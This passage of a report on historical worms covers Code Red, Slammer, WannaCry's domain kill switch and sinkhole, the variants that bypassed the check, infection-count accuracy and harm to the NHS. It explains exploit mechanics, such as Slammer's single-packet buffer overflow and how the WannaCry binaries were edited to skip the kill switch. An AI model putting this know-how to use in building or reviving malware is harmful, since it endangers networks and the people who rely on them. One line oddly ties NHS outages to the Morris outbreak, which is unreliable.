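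The fixed random seed limited the worm only until a person replaced the code. Running copies of version 1 could not correct the flaw, however many useless probes they sent. The worm's author, or someone else with the code, fixed it in a week by changing one byte.

### How CAIDA measured version 2

Without the shared lists, CAIDA had to rely on the volume of random probes. Its monitored block was almost empty, so few computers had a legitimate reason to connect to it. Moore and colleagues observed that an infected host sent about 11 probes a second, so a block covering 1/256 of the addresses would receive one from each host about every 23 seconds. The researchers added data from two smaller blocks at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and counted a host as infected if it sent at least two web connection requests to nonexistent machines.

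The worst interruption came near the peak, at 16:30 UTC on 19 July, when a filter that the campus had installed against the worm cut off the main monitor. CAIDA had to continue with sampled records from the router. These records had a half-hour gap, after which 7,700 hosts seemed to appear in a single minute. Moore and colleagues believe the true rate tapered smoothly, but they cannot say how long the worm kept infecting 2,000 hosts a minute.

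They also counted addresses rather than machines. Many providers give a computer a new address when it reconnects, so one infected machine can appear several times. A group of machines can also share one public address and appear as one. Between 2 and 16 August, CAIDA saw about two million infected addresses, but no more than 143,000 were active in any ten-minute period. Moore and colleagues conclude that address counts become unreliable over periods longer than 24 hours. The July figure of 359,000 covers a period within that limit. CERT/CC, working from reports sent to it, put the first wave at 280,000 hosts or more.

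Estimates of how fast the worm grew also differ. The table converts between growth rates and doubling times as in the Morris worm example (doubling time is ln 2 divided by the hourly growth rate).

| Source | Outbreak | New victims per infected host per hour | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staniford and colleagues | July | 1.8 | 23 minutes |
| Moore and colleagues, CAIDA case study | July | 1.6 | 26 minutes |
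| *Inside the Slammer Worm* | July | 1.1 | 37 minutes |
| Staniford and colleagues | August | 0.7 | 59 minutes |

The CAIDA case study puts Code Red's doubling time at 26 minutes, and the Slammer paper puts it at 37. The difference matters for planning a response, because growth from 100 infected hosts to 100,000 takes 4.3 hours at the first rate and 6.1 hours at the second.

The peak infection rate in July favours the 26-minute doubling time over the 37-minute one. If no hosts are cleaned, the growth equation gives its highest infection rate, bN/4, when half the pool is infected. For a pool of 360,000 hosts, a doubling time of 26 minutes gives a peak of 2,400 new infections a minute, and 37 minutes gives about 1,700. CAIDA observed more than 2,000. The 37-minute figure could still be right if the pool was considerably larger than 360,000, as Zou and colleagues' estimate of the share infected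 would imply.

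## Slammer and the limits of clearing a worm by rebooting

Slammer, which spread around the world on 25 January 2003, had no fixed target or schedule for defenders to exploit. Its apparent weakness, shared with Code Red, was that it existed only in memory, so a restart erased it. But a restarted server was still unpatched, and both worms probed the Internet so heavily that they usually reinfected it before long.

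### How one packet took over a server

Slammer attacked Microsoft's database software, SQL Server 2000, and its desktop version, MSDE. Many victims did not know they were running the software because it came built into other Microsoft programs, according to a Wired article by Paul Boutin excerpted in Emergic's *Slammer Worm Working Insight* (2003). A directory service in the software helped applications find the right database. The service took requests on UDP port 1434. UDP is a protocol that lets a computer send a message in a single packet without first opening a connection.

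The directory service had a buffer overflow, a bug in which a program copies data into a space that is too small and overwrites the neighbouring memory. AusCERT's *Microsoft SQL Slammer Worm Propagation* (2003), which reprints a brief by the security company ISS, identifies the kind of request that triggered it. An infection went as follows:

1. A packet arrived that began with a byte of value 4. This byte told the service to build a name for a Windows settings entry from the data that followed, which was too long for the space available.
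2. The excess data overwrote the record of where the processor should go after handling the request. The processor went to the worm's instructions instead, which were in the same packet.
3. The worm found the Windows functions it needed and read the number of milliseconds since the machine had started. It used this number as the seed for its random number generator.
4. It generated an address, sent a copy of itself to port 1434 there, and repeated this until someone shut down the database program or restarted the machine.

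The whole worm was 376 bytes long, or 404 with packet headers. Microsoft (2002) had published a patch for the bug on 24 July 2002, six months before the outbreak.

Slammer could spread without a file on disk because the code running in memory contained everything needed to infect the next host. To survive a restart, the worm would have needed extra code to save a copy to disk and make Windows run it at startup. Nobody has identified the author, so it is unclear whether the omission was deliberate.

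### What the worm gained by staying in memory

Slammer benefited from having no file for antivirus software to examine. Most scanners checked files when a program opened or created them, so they would not detect the worm, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *"New" slammer and BHO's*.

Staying in memory also kept the worm small, which helped it spread quickly. Code Red was about ten times as large, and each of its threads had to wait for a reply or a timeout before trying another address. Slammer sent its packets without waiting, so its speed depended mainly on the infected machine's bandwidth. Moore and colleagues calculate that a machine with a 100-megabit connection could in principle send more than 30,000 copies a second. The fastest machine they observed sent 26,000 a second, and the average early in the outbreak was about 4,000.

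A worm limited by bandwidth can send only half as many packets if each packet is twice as large. If the code for surviving a restart had doubled Slammer's size, the number of infected machines would have doubled about every 17 seconds instead of every 8.5, which is still too fast for any administrator to respond. Slammer's speed therefore depended much more on fitting in a single packet and not waiting for replies than on the bytes it saved by not writing to disk.

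### How fast it spread

*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, by Moore, Paxson and colleagues, reports that the number of infected hosts doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take one second, during the first minute. At that rate, one infected host would become 75,000 in about two and a third minutes. The outbreak slowed as it filled the available bandwidth, but after about three minutes it still reached its full rate of more than 55 million scans a second. It infected over 90% of vulnerable hosts within ten minutes.

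If 75,000 hosts shared those 55 million scans, each sent about 730 a second, less than a fifth of the early average. By then the copies were competing with one another for bandwidth. John Kristoff, who worked on DePaul University's network, recalls in APNIC's *Slammer* (2023) that a handful of infected hosts filled the university's external connection.

The figure of at least 75,000 infected hosts comes from Moore and colleagues, who recorded 74,856 addresses in the first half hour. *1434 traffic* (Weeks, 2003) quotes a separate count of about 80,000, up to 9 a.m. US Eastern time, from DShield, a project that pools firewall logs. *SQL Slammer Hits Web Hard* (Bekker, 2003) gave only 35,000 two days after the release, but that figure is probably wrong because Moore and colleagues' count is a minimum.

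### How long a rebooted server stayed clean

On 26 January, ISS told administrators that rebooting a server would remove Slammer, but warned that the worm would probably soon reinfect the server if it was unprotected.

At 55 million random scans a second, the worm probed each address once every 78 seconds on average (2^32 addresses divided by 55 million). By chance, some servers would have gone longer without a probe, but only about one in 2,000 would have gone ten minutes.

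In the growth equation, rebooting raises only g, the cleaning rate. When nearly every vulnerable host runs the worm, an infected host finds one vulnerable host every 78 seconds on average, so b is about 46 an hour. If every owner rebooted once an hour, g would be 1 an hour, and the infected share would settle at 1 − 1/46, or about 98%. The table gives the same calculation for less frequent reboots and for Code Red.

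| Worm and basis of the estimate | Average wait for a probe | Infected share with hourly reboots | Infected share with daily reboots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, 55 million scans a second | 78 seconds | 98% | 99.9% |
| Slammer, 90% of the Internet scanned in 10 minutes | 4.3 minutes | 93% | 99.7% |
| Code Red, 359,000 hosts at 11 probes a second | 18 minutes | 70% | 99% |
| Code Red, 1.6 victims per infected host per hour | 37.5 minutes | 38% | 97% |

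This report includes the slower estimate for Slammer because Moore and colleagues say that 55 million scans a second would cover 90% of the Internet in a little more than ten minutes. Purely random scanning at that rate would take only three minutes. They do not explain the difference, but rebooting fails to clear the worm under either estimate.

These calculations leave out several things that would have lengthened the wait. They assume that every probe arrives, although congestion and firewalls stopped some, and that the scanning rate stays at its peak. They also assume that nobody patches and that a server becomes vulnerable again immediately, with no startup time.

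Keeping b fixed, by contrast, makes rebooting look more effective than it was. If reboots had removed many copies of Slammer, the remaining copies would have had more bandwidth and scanned faster. Early in the outbreak, when there was bandwidth to spare, each copy found a new victim about every 12 seconds. To end the outbreak by rebooting alone, owners would have had to restart every vulnerable server more than once every 12 seconds or so.

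A US government notice, *W32/SQLSlammer* (2003), told administrators to unplug the network cable, reboot, install Microsoft's update from a CD or other removable storage, reboot again and only then reconnect. Rebooting cleared the worm, and staying disconnected kept the server from being reinfected before the update fixed the vulnerability.

### Code Red and the office working day

Code Red scanned much more slowly than Slammer, so a reboot gave an owner more time to install the patch. With 359,000 infected hosts each sending 11 probes a second, the worm probed a given address about once every 18 minutes on average. The growth rate that Moore and colleagues fitted to the July outbreak, 1.6 new victims an hour for each infected host, implies an interval about twice as long. The probe count may include repeated attempts to reach the same address, which could explain part of the gap. *The Spread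 of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of conference slides by Weaver, Staniford and colleagues, gives a rate of only about 6 scans a second, which agrees better with the observed growth.

A server that took ten minutes to patch on a live connection had about a 42% chance of being infected during that time with the shorter wait, and about 23% with the longer one. Both figures fit reports that many machines were infected while their owners were patching them.

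Office workers also unintentionally tested rebooting on a large scale when they turned off their computers at night. In August 2001, Moore and colleagues saw the number of infected hosts rise sharply at about 8 a.m. local time and fall in the afternoon and evening. They suspect that many of these hosts were desktop computers whose users did not know they were running a web server. Turning a computer off erased Code Red, so one that was scanning again the next day must have been reinfected. This evidence is clearest for the first days of August, because from August 4 the counts also include CodeRedII, which survived restarts.

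Patching made more difference. In daily surveys of the machines infected in July, the share that had been patched grew by only about 1.5 percentage points a day in late July, despite heavy news coverage. After the worm returned on 1 August, the patched share rose from 32% to 64%.

### Filtering port 1434

Slammer's traffic fell because network operators blocked UDP packets addressed to port 1434 and owners disconnected or patched infected servers. Even filters installed within an hour were too late to limit the spread. The worm was released late on a Friday night in much of the United States, and Weaver and colleagues date the start of a substantial response to two or three hours later. CERT/CC's *CERT Advisory CA-2003-04 MS-SQL Server Worm* (2003) recommended filters only as an addition to the patch, to limit the damage from systems already infected.

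Filters may still have slowed reinfection by cutting the number of probes that reached a rebooted server. If they had stopped 99% of probes, the average wait for the next probe would have grown from 78 seconds to about two hours, which is enough time to install a patch. An infected machine on the same side of the filter could still reach the server, but a single copy sending 26,000 random scans a second would take nearly two days on average to try any particular address.

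Port 1434 was unusually easy to block. Existing routers could recognise Slammer's packets by their port number, and little essential Internet traffic used that port. Moore and colleagues think that if the worm had used port 53, which carries the lookups that turn website names into addresses, or port 80, which carries web traffic, blocking the port could have done more harm than the worm.

Even so, Kristoff recalls that large providers were reluctant to act as firewalls for their customers because they saw their job as delivering packets, although many did add temporary filters. At DePaul, he had the routers limit all outgoing UDP traffic, regardless of port, to 10 megabits a second on each 100-megabit connection, because ordinary programs almost never sent more than that. This would have held the infected machines behind each connection to about 3,000 scans a second in total.

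The worst disruption lasted through the weekend. Bekker reported that technical staff mostly had the problem under control by late Saturday, though some were still patching on Monday morning. Datamation described nearly three days of disruption, with traffic rising again when European offices opened on Monday. eWeek reported that sensors run by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, were still receiving about 4,000 packets a minute late on the first day, half the morning peak.

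### The errors in the random number generator

Slammer picked its targets with the same kind of generator as Code Red. The intended formula, in which the constant added at each step is called the increment, was:

next number = (current number × 214,013 + 2,531,011) mod 2^32

The author made two mistakes in programming it. Moore and colleagues think that the author meant to subtract a negative increment, which would have kept zero bytes out of the worm's code, but got the negative number wrong by one and then added it. The increment became even, although it should have been odd. The author also used the wrong instruction to clear a small storage slot in the processor. A value left in that slot, which depended on the version of a SQL Server file, then altered the increment further. (Weaver and colleagues count three mistakes because they list the wrong number and the addition separately.)

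A generator with 16 possible numbers shows why an even increment matters. If each step multiplies by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16, the sequence visits all 16 numbers before it repeats. If the increment is 4 instead of 3, a sequence that starts at 0 visits only 0, 4, 8 and 12, and one that starts at 3 stays at 3.

Slammer's numbers split into separate loops in the same way. The last two binary digits, which were part of the first of the four numbers in an Internet address, never changed. A copy that started with an address beginning with 198 could try only addresses beginning with 2, 6, 10 and so on in steps of four. Each copy could therefore reach at most a quarter of the Internet.

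This did little to slow the outbreak because, unlike the copies of Code Red's version 1, these copies had different seeds. Two servers had rarely been running for the same number of milliseconds, so their copies usually started at different points and often in different loops. A loop with a quarter of all addresses also received about a quarter of the copies, so every address got roughly the same number of probes.

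The errors caused more trouble for the researchers. They monitored about one address in 16,000, and a copy whose loop contained none of those addresses never appeared in their data. They could still estimate the worldwide scanning rate, because the copies together spread their probes evenly across addresses. But they could not count the infected hosts accurately during the first minutes, and their total of 75,000 is only a minimum. Compiling a full list of infected machines to clean up required monitoring addresses in every loop, and the loops differed between versions of the SQL Server file.

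### Slammer's traffic in later years

Slammer kept circulating long after the emergency. *SQL Slammer doing the rounds again?* (Tancsa, 2003) noted in November 2003 that the number of sources had risen slightly over the previous 70 days. *Take Back Wednesday?* (Ullrich, 2016) reports that DShield was seeing 20,000 to 30,000 sources a day in 2003 and 2004. InformationWeek's *Oldies But Goodies* gives several reasons, including that some owners restored crashed systems from old copies without the patch and that some users did not know they had SQL Server.

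By October 2010 the numbers were much smaller. In *Cyber Security Awareness Month Activity*, Liston (2010) counted 153 source addresses in one day's security alerts and asked readers to spend the month reporting infected machines to their owners and providers. In *SQL Slammer Clean-up*, Liston (2010) reported that about 13 of the 47 most persistent sources seemed to have gone silent. But the number of infected addresses his sensors detected each day had risen from 54 to 79.

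A commenter on Liston's first post put Slammer's traffic at about 5 kilobits a second for each block of 65,536 addresses. That is about one and a half packets a second, so the worm was still trying each address about twice a day. An unpatched server that restarted once a month would have been clean for about twelve hours after each restart and infected about 98% of the time. This matches the share calculated for hourly reboots at the peak of the outbreak, because the worm was scanning more slowly but had a month between restarts to find the server.

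The traffic then dropped suddenly. *Port 1434* (Shortt, 2011) reports that DShield's daily records for that port fell from about 61,000 on 8 March 2011 to 1,400 on 11 March. Kaspersky's *The decline and fall of Slammer?* (2011) describes a similar fall in the number of computers attacked each day, from at least 200,000 to about 15,000, while the number of sources fell only from 711 to 296. Kaspersky considered the Japanese earthquake, a Microsoft update and filtering by a large provider, but found no convincing explanation. The cause may have been a few very busy machines going offline. A commenter on Shortt's post found that a single block of addresses had sent two thirds of the Slammer traffic reaching his network around the time of the drop.

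In *An analysis on the re-emergence of SQL Slammer worm*, Chindipha and Irwin (2017) found that packets on port 1434 increased between 2014 and 2016 at two monitoring networks run by Rhodes University in South Africa. Check Point's *SQL Slammer Comeback* describes a spike in attack attempts in late November and early December 2016. At that time, Ullrich was seeing about 50 sources a day, but he could not tell whether they were infected or belonged to research projects.

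In early 2023, Kristoff monitored about 300 widely distributed systems for several weeks and never received the worm's packet. He concluded that Slammer was dead for all practical purposes. Some of the filters are still in place and occasionally block legitimate traffic. For example, when Kristoff sent a name lookup to Northwestern University from port 1433, he got an answer, but the same lookup from port 1434 failed.

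## The WannaCry domain check that stopped new infections

WannaCry began spreading on 12 May 2017. It encrypted the files on each Windows computer it infected and displayed a demand for $300 in Bitcoin to unlock them. When a copy started, it first requested a page from an unregistered web domain, and it quit if it got an answer. That afternoon Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the domain to track the outbreak, and most new copies then quit as soon as they started.

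Hutchins's single registration affected every copy of WannaCry that could connect to the domain. Defenders had no such remote control over Code Red or Slammer. Code Red's notworm file worked only on the machine that held it.

### What the check did

The worm broke in through a flaw in SMB, the protocol that Windows computers use to share files. It used an attack program called EternalBlue, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked and which allegedly came from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw two months before the attack.

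The security company that employed Hutchins reconstructed the check in Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), a review published that December. An infection went as follows:

1. A running copy broke into a vulnerable computer and started the worm's main program there.
2. The program requested a page from one domain, a jumble of 41 characters written into its code. It asked for a direct connection and refused any stored copy of the page.
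3. If the request succeeded, the program closed the connection and quit. The content of the page made no difference.
4. If the request failed, the program installed itself as a Windows service, which starts whenever the computer does. It then attacked other machines and unpacked the part that encrypted files.
5. The service stopped after 24 hours. When the computer next restarted, the program ran again from step 2.

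A copy made this request only when it started, so copies already running when the domain came online could keep breaking into other machines for up to a day. The new copies they started there got an answer from the domain and quit.

### How Hutchins registered the domain

Hutchins described the events the next day in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), posted under his online name, MalwareTech. He came back from lunch at about 14:30 British time to find reports of infected hospital systems across the country. He ran a copy of the worm on a test machine, saw it request an unregistered domain, and bought the domain. It cost $10.69, according to a Guardian report that BGR quotes.

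This was routine work for him. Much malware receives commands from a control server, which it finds through a domain name. Hutchins looked for domains of this kind that nobody owned, and had registered several thousand in the previous year. He pointed each one at a sinkhole, a server that defenders use to receive the traffic malware sends to a domain or address. Defenders can then see which addresses the requests come from and warn the victims, and sometimes they can also take control of the malware.

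Records of lookups for the domain show that the outbreak began at about 08:00 UTC. Salim Neino, the head of Kryptos Logic, later said the company discovered the check at about 14:00 UTC. The worm therefore had roughly six hours to spread freely.

For more than three hours after that, Hutchins did not know what registering the domain had done. An analyst at Talos, Cisco's security research group, asked for his copy of the worm and could not get it to do anything. At 18:23 British time, Hutchins asked an employee to find out whether the worm would move on to other domains, as some malware does. The employee reported, wrongly, that registering the domain had set off the encryption. Then Hutchins saw a message from Darien Huss, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, who said the opposite.

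Hutchins settled the question by running the worm twice more on his test machine. The first time, nothing happened. He then blocked the machine from reaching the domain and ran the worm again, and it encrypted his test files.

Company accounts differ on how much Hutchins knew before he registered the domain. Neino (2017) told Congress in *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino, Chief Executive Officer, Kryptos Logic* that the team had identified "what looked like an anti-detection mechanism" and then registered the domain. Leovy (2017), in *Pulling the plug on huge hacking*, a newspaper profile of Neino, likewise describes a researcher finding the kill switch and quickly acting on it. Hutchins's version is more convincing because he wrote it within a day and included his own confusion. The company's first long account, from late May, also says that nobody initially thought the domain was a kill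 switch.

### A deliberate stop or a test for analysts

One explanation for the check is that the attackers wanted a way to stop the worm if they lost control of it. The Guardian gave this explanation at the time, and the Belgian security company NVISO (2017) thought it most likely that the attackers had built in a kill switch and never used it.

Hutchins came to believe that the check was a badly designed test for a sandbox, an isolated system in which analysts run suspicious programs. Looking up an unregistered domain normally fails, but some sandboxes answer every lookup with an address of their own so that the malware behaves as if it were online. An answer from an unregistered domain would therefore mean that the worm was probably in a sandbox, and quitting would hide what it could do. Hutchins cited the Necurs trojan as a precedent. It looks up five random domains and quits if all five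 lead to the same address. WannaCry used one fixed domain, so registering it made every computer that could reach it look like a sandbox.

In *WannaCry Aftershock*, a 2019 study for the security company Sophos, Mackenzie also considers the sandbox test more likely. DomainTools, which sells domain data, adds that the behaviour may have been a bug.

Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, finds neither explanation satisfactory. Researchers often register the domains that malware contacts, so someone was bound to register this one quickly, and there were much better ways to build either a kill switch or a sandbox test. After the FBI arrested Hutchins over unrelated malware, some people suggested that he had planted the check himself. Grooten, who knew Hutchins, wrote in response that he was no more likely to have done it than any of Grooten's readers.

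The timing of the check slightly favours the explanation that it was a sandbox test. WannaCry made the check before doing anything else, as a program designed to hide from analysts must. A stop for a runaway worm would work better if running copies repeated the check, because otherwise they could keep attacking for a day. The attackers never registered the domain, but this is weak evidence either way because they had only six hours before Hutchins registered it.

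### Where the check gave no protection

Registering the domain did not recover files that WannaCry had already encrypted. Decrypting them required a key that only the attackers held, and Mackenzie reports that the attackers neither monitored payments nor provided a decryption tool. Victims without backups had little hope of recovering their files.

The check also failed to stop the worm on many company networks that send web traffic through a proxy, a server that fetches pages on behalf of the computers behind it. WannaCry tried to connect to the domain directly, so where only the proxy could reach the Internet, the attempt failed and the worm went ahead. NVISO analyst Didier Stevens (2017) confirmed this by altering the worm to use the proxy. The altered worm reached the domain and did not infect the machine.

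Some security measures removed the protection by mistake. Administrators normally block any domain that malware contacts, but a computer that could not reach this one was exposed to the full attack. Kryptos Logic believed that some Internet providers and firewall operators had temporarily blocked the domain. In a comment on Ullrich (2017), *WannaCry/WannaCrypt Ransomware Summary*, a Dutch customer said his provider cut off his connection because his browser had looked up the domain, although he had only opened a page that linked to it. A computer on which the worm was just starting would have lost its connection in the same way, so the worm would not have received the reply that made it quit.

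Ullrich told administrators not to block the domain and to make sure their machines could reach it without a proxy. Guidance on the website Get Safe Online gave the same advice and offered a workaround, which was to make the company's name server direct the domain to any internal machine that accepted web connections. The Dutch commenter noted that this machine's logs would also show which computers had contacted it.

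The growth equation shows roughly how much these gaps mattered. Let p be the share of vulnerable hosts that cannot reach the domain. Only these hosts spread the worm when attacked, so the infection rate falls from b to pb, and the outbreak dies out if pb is less than the cleaning rate, g. If each infected host would otherwise infect ten others before its owner cleaned it, the worm can keep growing only if more than a tenth of vulnerable hosts cannot reach the domain.

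But this assumes that the worm picks its victims evenly across the Internet, and WannaCry also attacked machines on its own local network, which usually sat behind the same proxy or filter. Inside a network that could not reach the domain, p was close to 1 and the worm spread as if nobody had registered the domain. After the first weekend, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported no sustained new attacks of the kind seen on Friday, but warned that existing infections could still spread within networks, possibly on a significant scale.

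### Keeping the sinkhole online

The protection lasted only as long as a server answered at the domain. Hutchins's sinkhole came close to its maximum load almost immediately, partly because he had sinkholed a very large botnet (a network of hijacked computers) the week before, and it was already using up the bandwidth.

Attackers then tried to knock the sinkhole offline. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), a company post from late May, describes floods of traffic over the first weekend from the Mirai botnet and several other sources. Mirai had previously disrupted Twitter and other large sites by attacking the company that handled their domain lookups. Neino told Congress in June that the attacks were continuing and that he did not know who was behind them. If the attacks had succeeded in the first two days, new copies of the worm would have started encrypting files again.

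French police also seized two of the team's servers because they thought the domain was helping to spread WannaCry, according to TechCrunch. Jamie Hankins, a colleague of Hutchins who kept the sinkhole running, slept on the couch where he worked and feared at every alert that the domain had gone down. The team later moved it to Cloudflare, which had far more capacity to keep it online.

Even a perfectly reliable sinkhole could not protect a network that lost its Internet connection. PC Gamer warned of this danger in *WannaCry ransomware could still wreak havoc if there’s an internet outage*. If an installed copy restarted during an outage, its domain check would get no answer and it would begin attacking other machines on the network. The copies it started on those machines would get no answer either, and would encrypt the files there.

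### The altered copies of 14 and 15 May

Hutchins warned on 13 May that nothing prevented the attackers from removing the check and trying again. Altered versions appeared the next day.

The first variant used the original domain with two letters changed. The security company Kaspersky saw it on a customer's machine in Russia at 01:53 UTC on 14 May, about 36 hours after Hutchins had registered the original. *WannaCry* (msuiche, 2017), a post by the researcher Matt Suiche, describes how he stopped it. Another researcher had caught a copy on a deliberately exposed machine and sent it to him. Suiche found the new domain in less than a minute, registered it and pointed it at Hutchins's sinkhole. By the time he posted the news, the domain had stopped the worm on about 10,000 machines in 76 countries.

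Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that the company registered the third domain on 15 May and that the domain received about one connection a second in the first few hours.

| Version | Domain check | Encryption | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 12 May | First domain | Worked | Hutchins registered the domain that afternoon |
| 14 May, new domain | Second domain, two letters different | Same as the original | Suiche registered the domain the same day |
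| 14 May, no working check | Bypassed | Damaged | Kaspersky had not seen it on customers' machines |
| 15 May | Third domain | Apparently the same | Check Point registered the domain the same day |

Kaspersky found the version without a working check in a file uploaded to VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files. This version could still spread, but the archive that held its encryption program was corrupt and only partly unpacked. Suiche thought this was probably a mistake that the attackers would soon correct. SecurityWeek reported a dispute about whether versions without a check were spreading at all. Some researchers believed that others had found only the encryption program, separated from the part that spread.

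Nobody has publicly identified who made these versions. In December 2017, the US government blamed North Korea for the original, but making the changes did not require its source code. Suiche concluded from the layout of the version without a check that someone had edited the finished program instead of compiling a new one. Kryptos Logic thought that the versions with new domains were also edits of the original file, made by someone with basic skills. It said that removing the kill switch would have been just as easy as changing the domain, and suspected that whoever released these versions meant researchers to find the new domains.

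Someone replaced the domain in WannaCry's code after a day and a half, a change the worm could not make itself. Code Red's shared address lists had lasted a week before someone corrected them. The WannaCry version with the new domain was just as easy to stop as the original.

### The copies that survived

By late 2018, the altered copies had almost entirely replaced the original. Mackenzie examined 5.1 million cases between October and December in which Sophos software blocked WannaCry from reaching a customer's computer. These cases involved 12,481 different files. The original appeared only 40 times, so few that Mackenzie attributed them to testing.

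Sophos obtained 2,725 of these files, which accounted for 97.8% of the detections. Every one bypassed the domain check. In about half, someone had deleted or changed the domain name, so the request always failed. In the others, the code skipped the check or ignored its result. As with the version Suiche had examined, someone appeared to have edited the finished program directly. Mackenzie took this as a sign that the original authors had not made the changes.

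Suiche had expected the encryption archive to be corrected, but it was still corrupt in all 2,725 files, and none of the samples Mackenzie ran encrypted anything. The most common file, with 29% of detections, was the one Kaspersky had found on VirusTotal on 14 May 2017.

Mackenzie's explanation resembles natural selection. Copies without a working check could spread where the original would quit, and owners had no reason to look for copies that did not encrypt files. People noticed the Morris worm because it overloaded its hosts, but these copies could stay on a network for years. Sophos blocked another 4.3 million attempts in August 2019 alone, although that number partly reflects how many customers it had.

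By then the domain check no longer stopped most of the WannaCry copies that Sophos saw attacking its customers. Those copies did little damage because of a second accident, the corrupt archive. Anyone able to edit the file could have replaced that archive with a working one.

Mackenzie also describes the altered copies as a crude vaccine, because a working copy of WannaCry supposedly skips a computer that already has the worm. But Kryptos Logic read the code and reported in its December review that the worm attacks any vulnerable machine, even one that is already infected.

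### Why requests do not equal machines

The sinkhole produced most of the figures for WannaCry's size, but they count several different things.

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May 2017 | About 200,000 | Requests to the sinkhole, as Kaspersky reported |
| 19 May 2017 | 416,989 | Connections that did not come from web browsers |
| Late May 2017 | 727,000 | Internet addresses that probably had a victim behind them |
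| Mid-June 2017 | More than 60 million | Infection attempts that the check had stopped |
| December 2017 | About 900 million | Requests since the outbreak began |
| June 2019 | About 60 million | Encryptions that the check prevented in that month |

The early totals included thousands of readers who clicked links to the domain on news sites. Hutchins explained in MalwareTech's *Note on WannaCrypt Infection Count Accuracy* (2017) that his live map could not exclude them, so he published a separate count without browser visits. He called it a total of connections, but it looks more like a count of addresses, because the company reported that many individual addresses were each sending hundreds or thousands of requests a day.

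The sinkhole's records can therefore overstate or understate the number of infected computers, depending on whether one counts requests or addresses. Suppose an office has 50 unpatched computers that share one Internet address, and an infected machine on the network breaks into each of them 20 times in a day. The sinkhole receives 1,000 requests from one address, so counting requests gives 20 times too many computers and counting addresses gives 50 times too few. In June 2017 the sinkhole received about 275,000 requests in two days from one hospital on the US east coast, probably far more than the number of computers the hospital had.

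Other errors are harder to estimate. Changing addresses inflate the count, as they did for Code Red, and an infected machine that restarts sends a new request. Machines behind proxies never appeared in the data, as Kaspersky pointed out in a statement carried by Information Security Buzz. These were among the machines most likely to have lost their files. Gary Warner, a computer forensics researcher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, said in a Newswise release that the high counts came from computers that had reached the domain, which made the worm quit.

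The altered copies make the later figures harder to interpret. Hankins supplied the figure of 60 million prevented encryptions for June 2019, which Mackenzie takes as a sign that thousands of computers may still have had the original worm. But a copy that requests the page and ignores the answer sends the sinkhole the same request as one that quits, and about half of the files Sophos examined seem to have worked that way. Some of the 60 million requests may therefore have come from copies that the check did not stop and that could not encrypt anything. Sophos would also have missed any original copy that quit at every restart, because that copy would never have attacked a Sophos customer.

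Kryptos Logic's best-known claim, that 16 million ransoms were averted, comes from the title of its May post. In the text, the company estimates that 14 to 16 million "infections and reinfections" were averted. It used the number of requests from each address to estimate how many machines were behind it, and assumed that a Windows computer restarts one to three times a day. The total is about 20 infections and reinfections for each of the 727,000 addresses.

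This figure overstates the number of ransoms prevented. An unpatched computer that the worm broke into ten times could be counted ten times, but the worm could have held its files to ransom only once. Without the check, the owner would also have noticed the first attack and probably disconnected the machine, so many of the later attempts would not have happened. The same post gives a more useful estimate, that the worm entered 2 to 3 million computers without encrypting them, or about three or four computers for each address.

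Even that figure is uncertain. For one organisation that sent nearly 150,000 requests, the company could say only that between 15,000 and 150,000 machines were involved. Its estimates grew quickly. The May post said that the worm had disrupted a few hundred thousand systems before the registration, but Neino told Congress in June that it might have affected 1 to 2 million. He also said that the attempts blocked in the first month could have hit at least 10 to 15 million separate systems. He did not explain either increase, and his company sold a monitoring service based on its sinkholes.

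None of these figures measures how many computers would have lost their files without the check. The number could have been well above 3 million, because each computer the check protected also did not attack others. Kryptos Logic suggested tens of millions, but that estimate depends on how many vulnerable computers the worm could still have reached, which the sinkhole could not measure.

### Harm to the English health service

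The clearest account of the damage, and of what registering the domain prevented, is *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. It covers only one victim, the National Health Service in England.

WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. It locked staff out of devices at 34 of them and at 595 family doctors' practices. The other 46 trusts did not report infections but still lost services, in some cases because they had shut down email and other systems before central advice reached them. Trusts could no longer receive external email, and staff used pen and paper and WhatsApp on their own phones. Some sites had also shut down systems during the Morris outbreak and lost services as a result.

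NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the true total at about 19,500. At least 139 patients with possible cancer had an urgent referral cancelled. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. No trust reported harm to a patient. The government said that no NHS organisation paid the ransom, but it did not know how much the disruption had cost.

The National Audit Office concluded that the attack could have caused more disruption if a researcher had not activated the kill switch. It dates the activation to the evening of 12 May, but Hutchins had registered the domain that afternoon and learned what it did in the evening.

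Its findings give some idea of how much the registration helped. Between 15 May and mid-September, health officials found 92 more organisations, including 21 trusts, whose systems had tried to contact the domain but whose staff were not locked out. Some of these had probably caught the worm after Hutchins registered the domain. Others may have contacted it only as part of their security work, and officials could not tell the two groups apart. The count also leaves out computers that the check protected inside the 34 infected trusts.

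Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in either the North region or the Midlands and East region. NHS England believed that these regions suffered most because the worm reached them early on 12 May, before the check took effect. This explanation fits the other evidence, although regional differences in computer networks could also have contributed.

The inquiry found that patching, as well as the domain, helped limit the attack. All the infected organisations had unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows, though properly managed firewalls would have protected them anyway. By Sunday evening, two days after the attack began, 44% of family doctors' practices had installed the necessary patches, which reduced the number of machines the worm could infect when staff returned on Monday.

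## End dates, infection markers and predictable domains in other worms

Fixed rules limited many worms besides the Morris worm, Code Red, Slammer and WannaCry. Some stopped on a preset end date, without any help from defenders. Others attacked a fixed target, skipped machines that carried a certain mark or fetched instructions from domains that outsiders could predict. Rules like these let defenders exploit how a worm was written or what it depended on. Conficker provides the fullest record of what happens when defenders do this while a worm's authors are still working on it.

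### End dates

CodeRedII, released on 4 August 2001, used the same IIS weakness as Code Red but shared none of its code. It survived restarts and installed a back door that let anyone control the machine. It also shut itself down on 1 October, a feature Paxson calls a safety valve.

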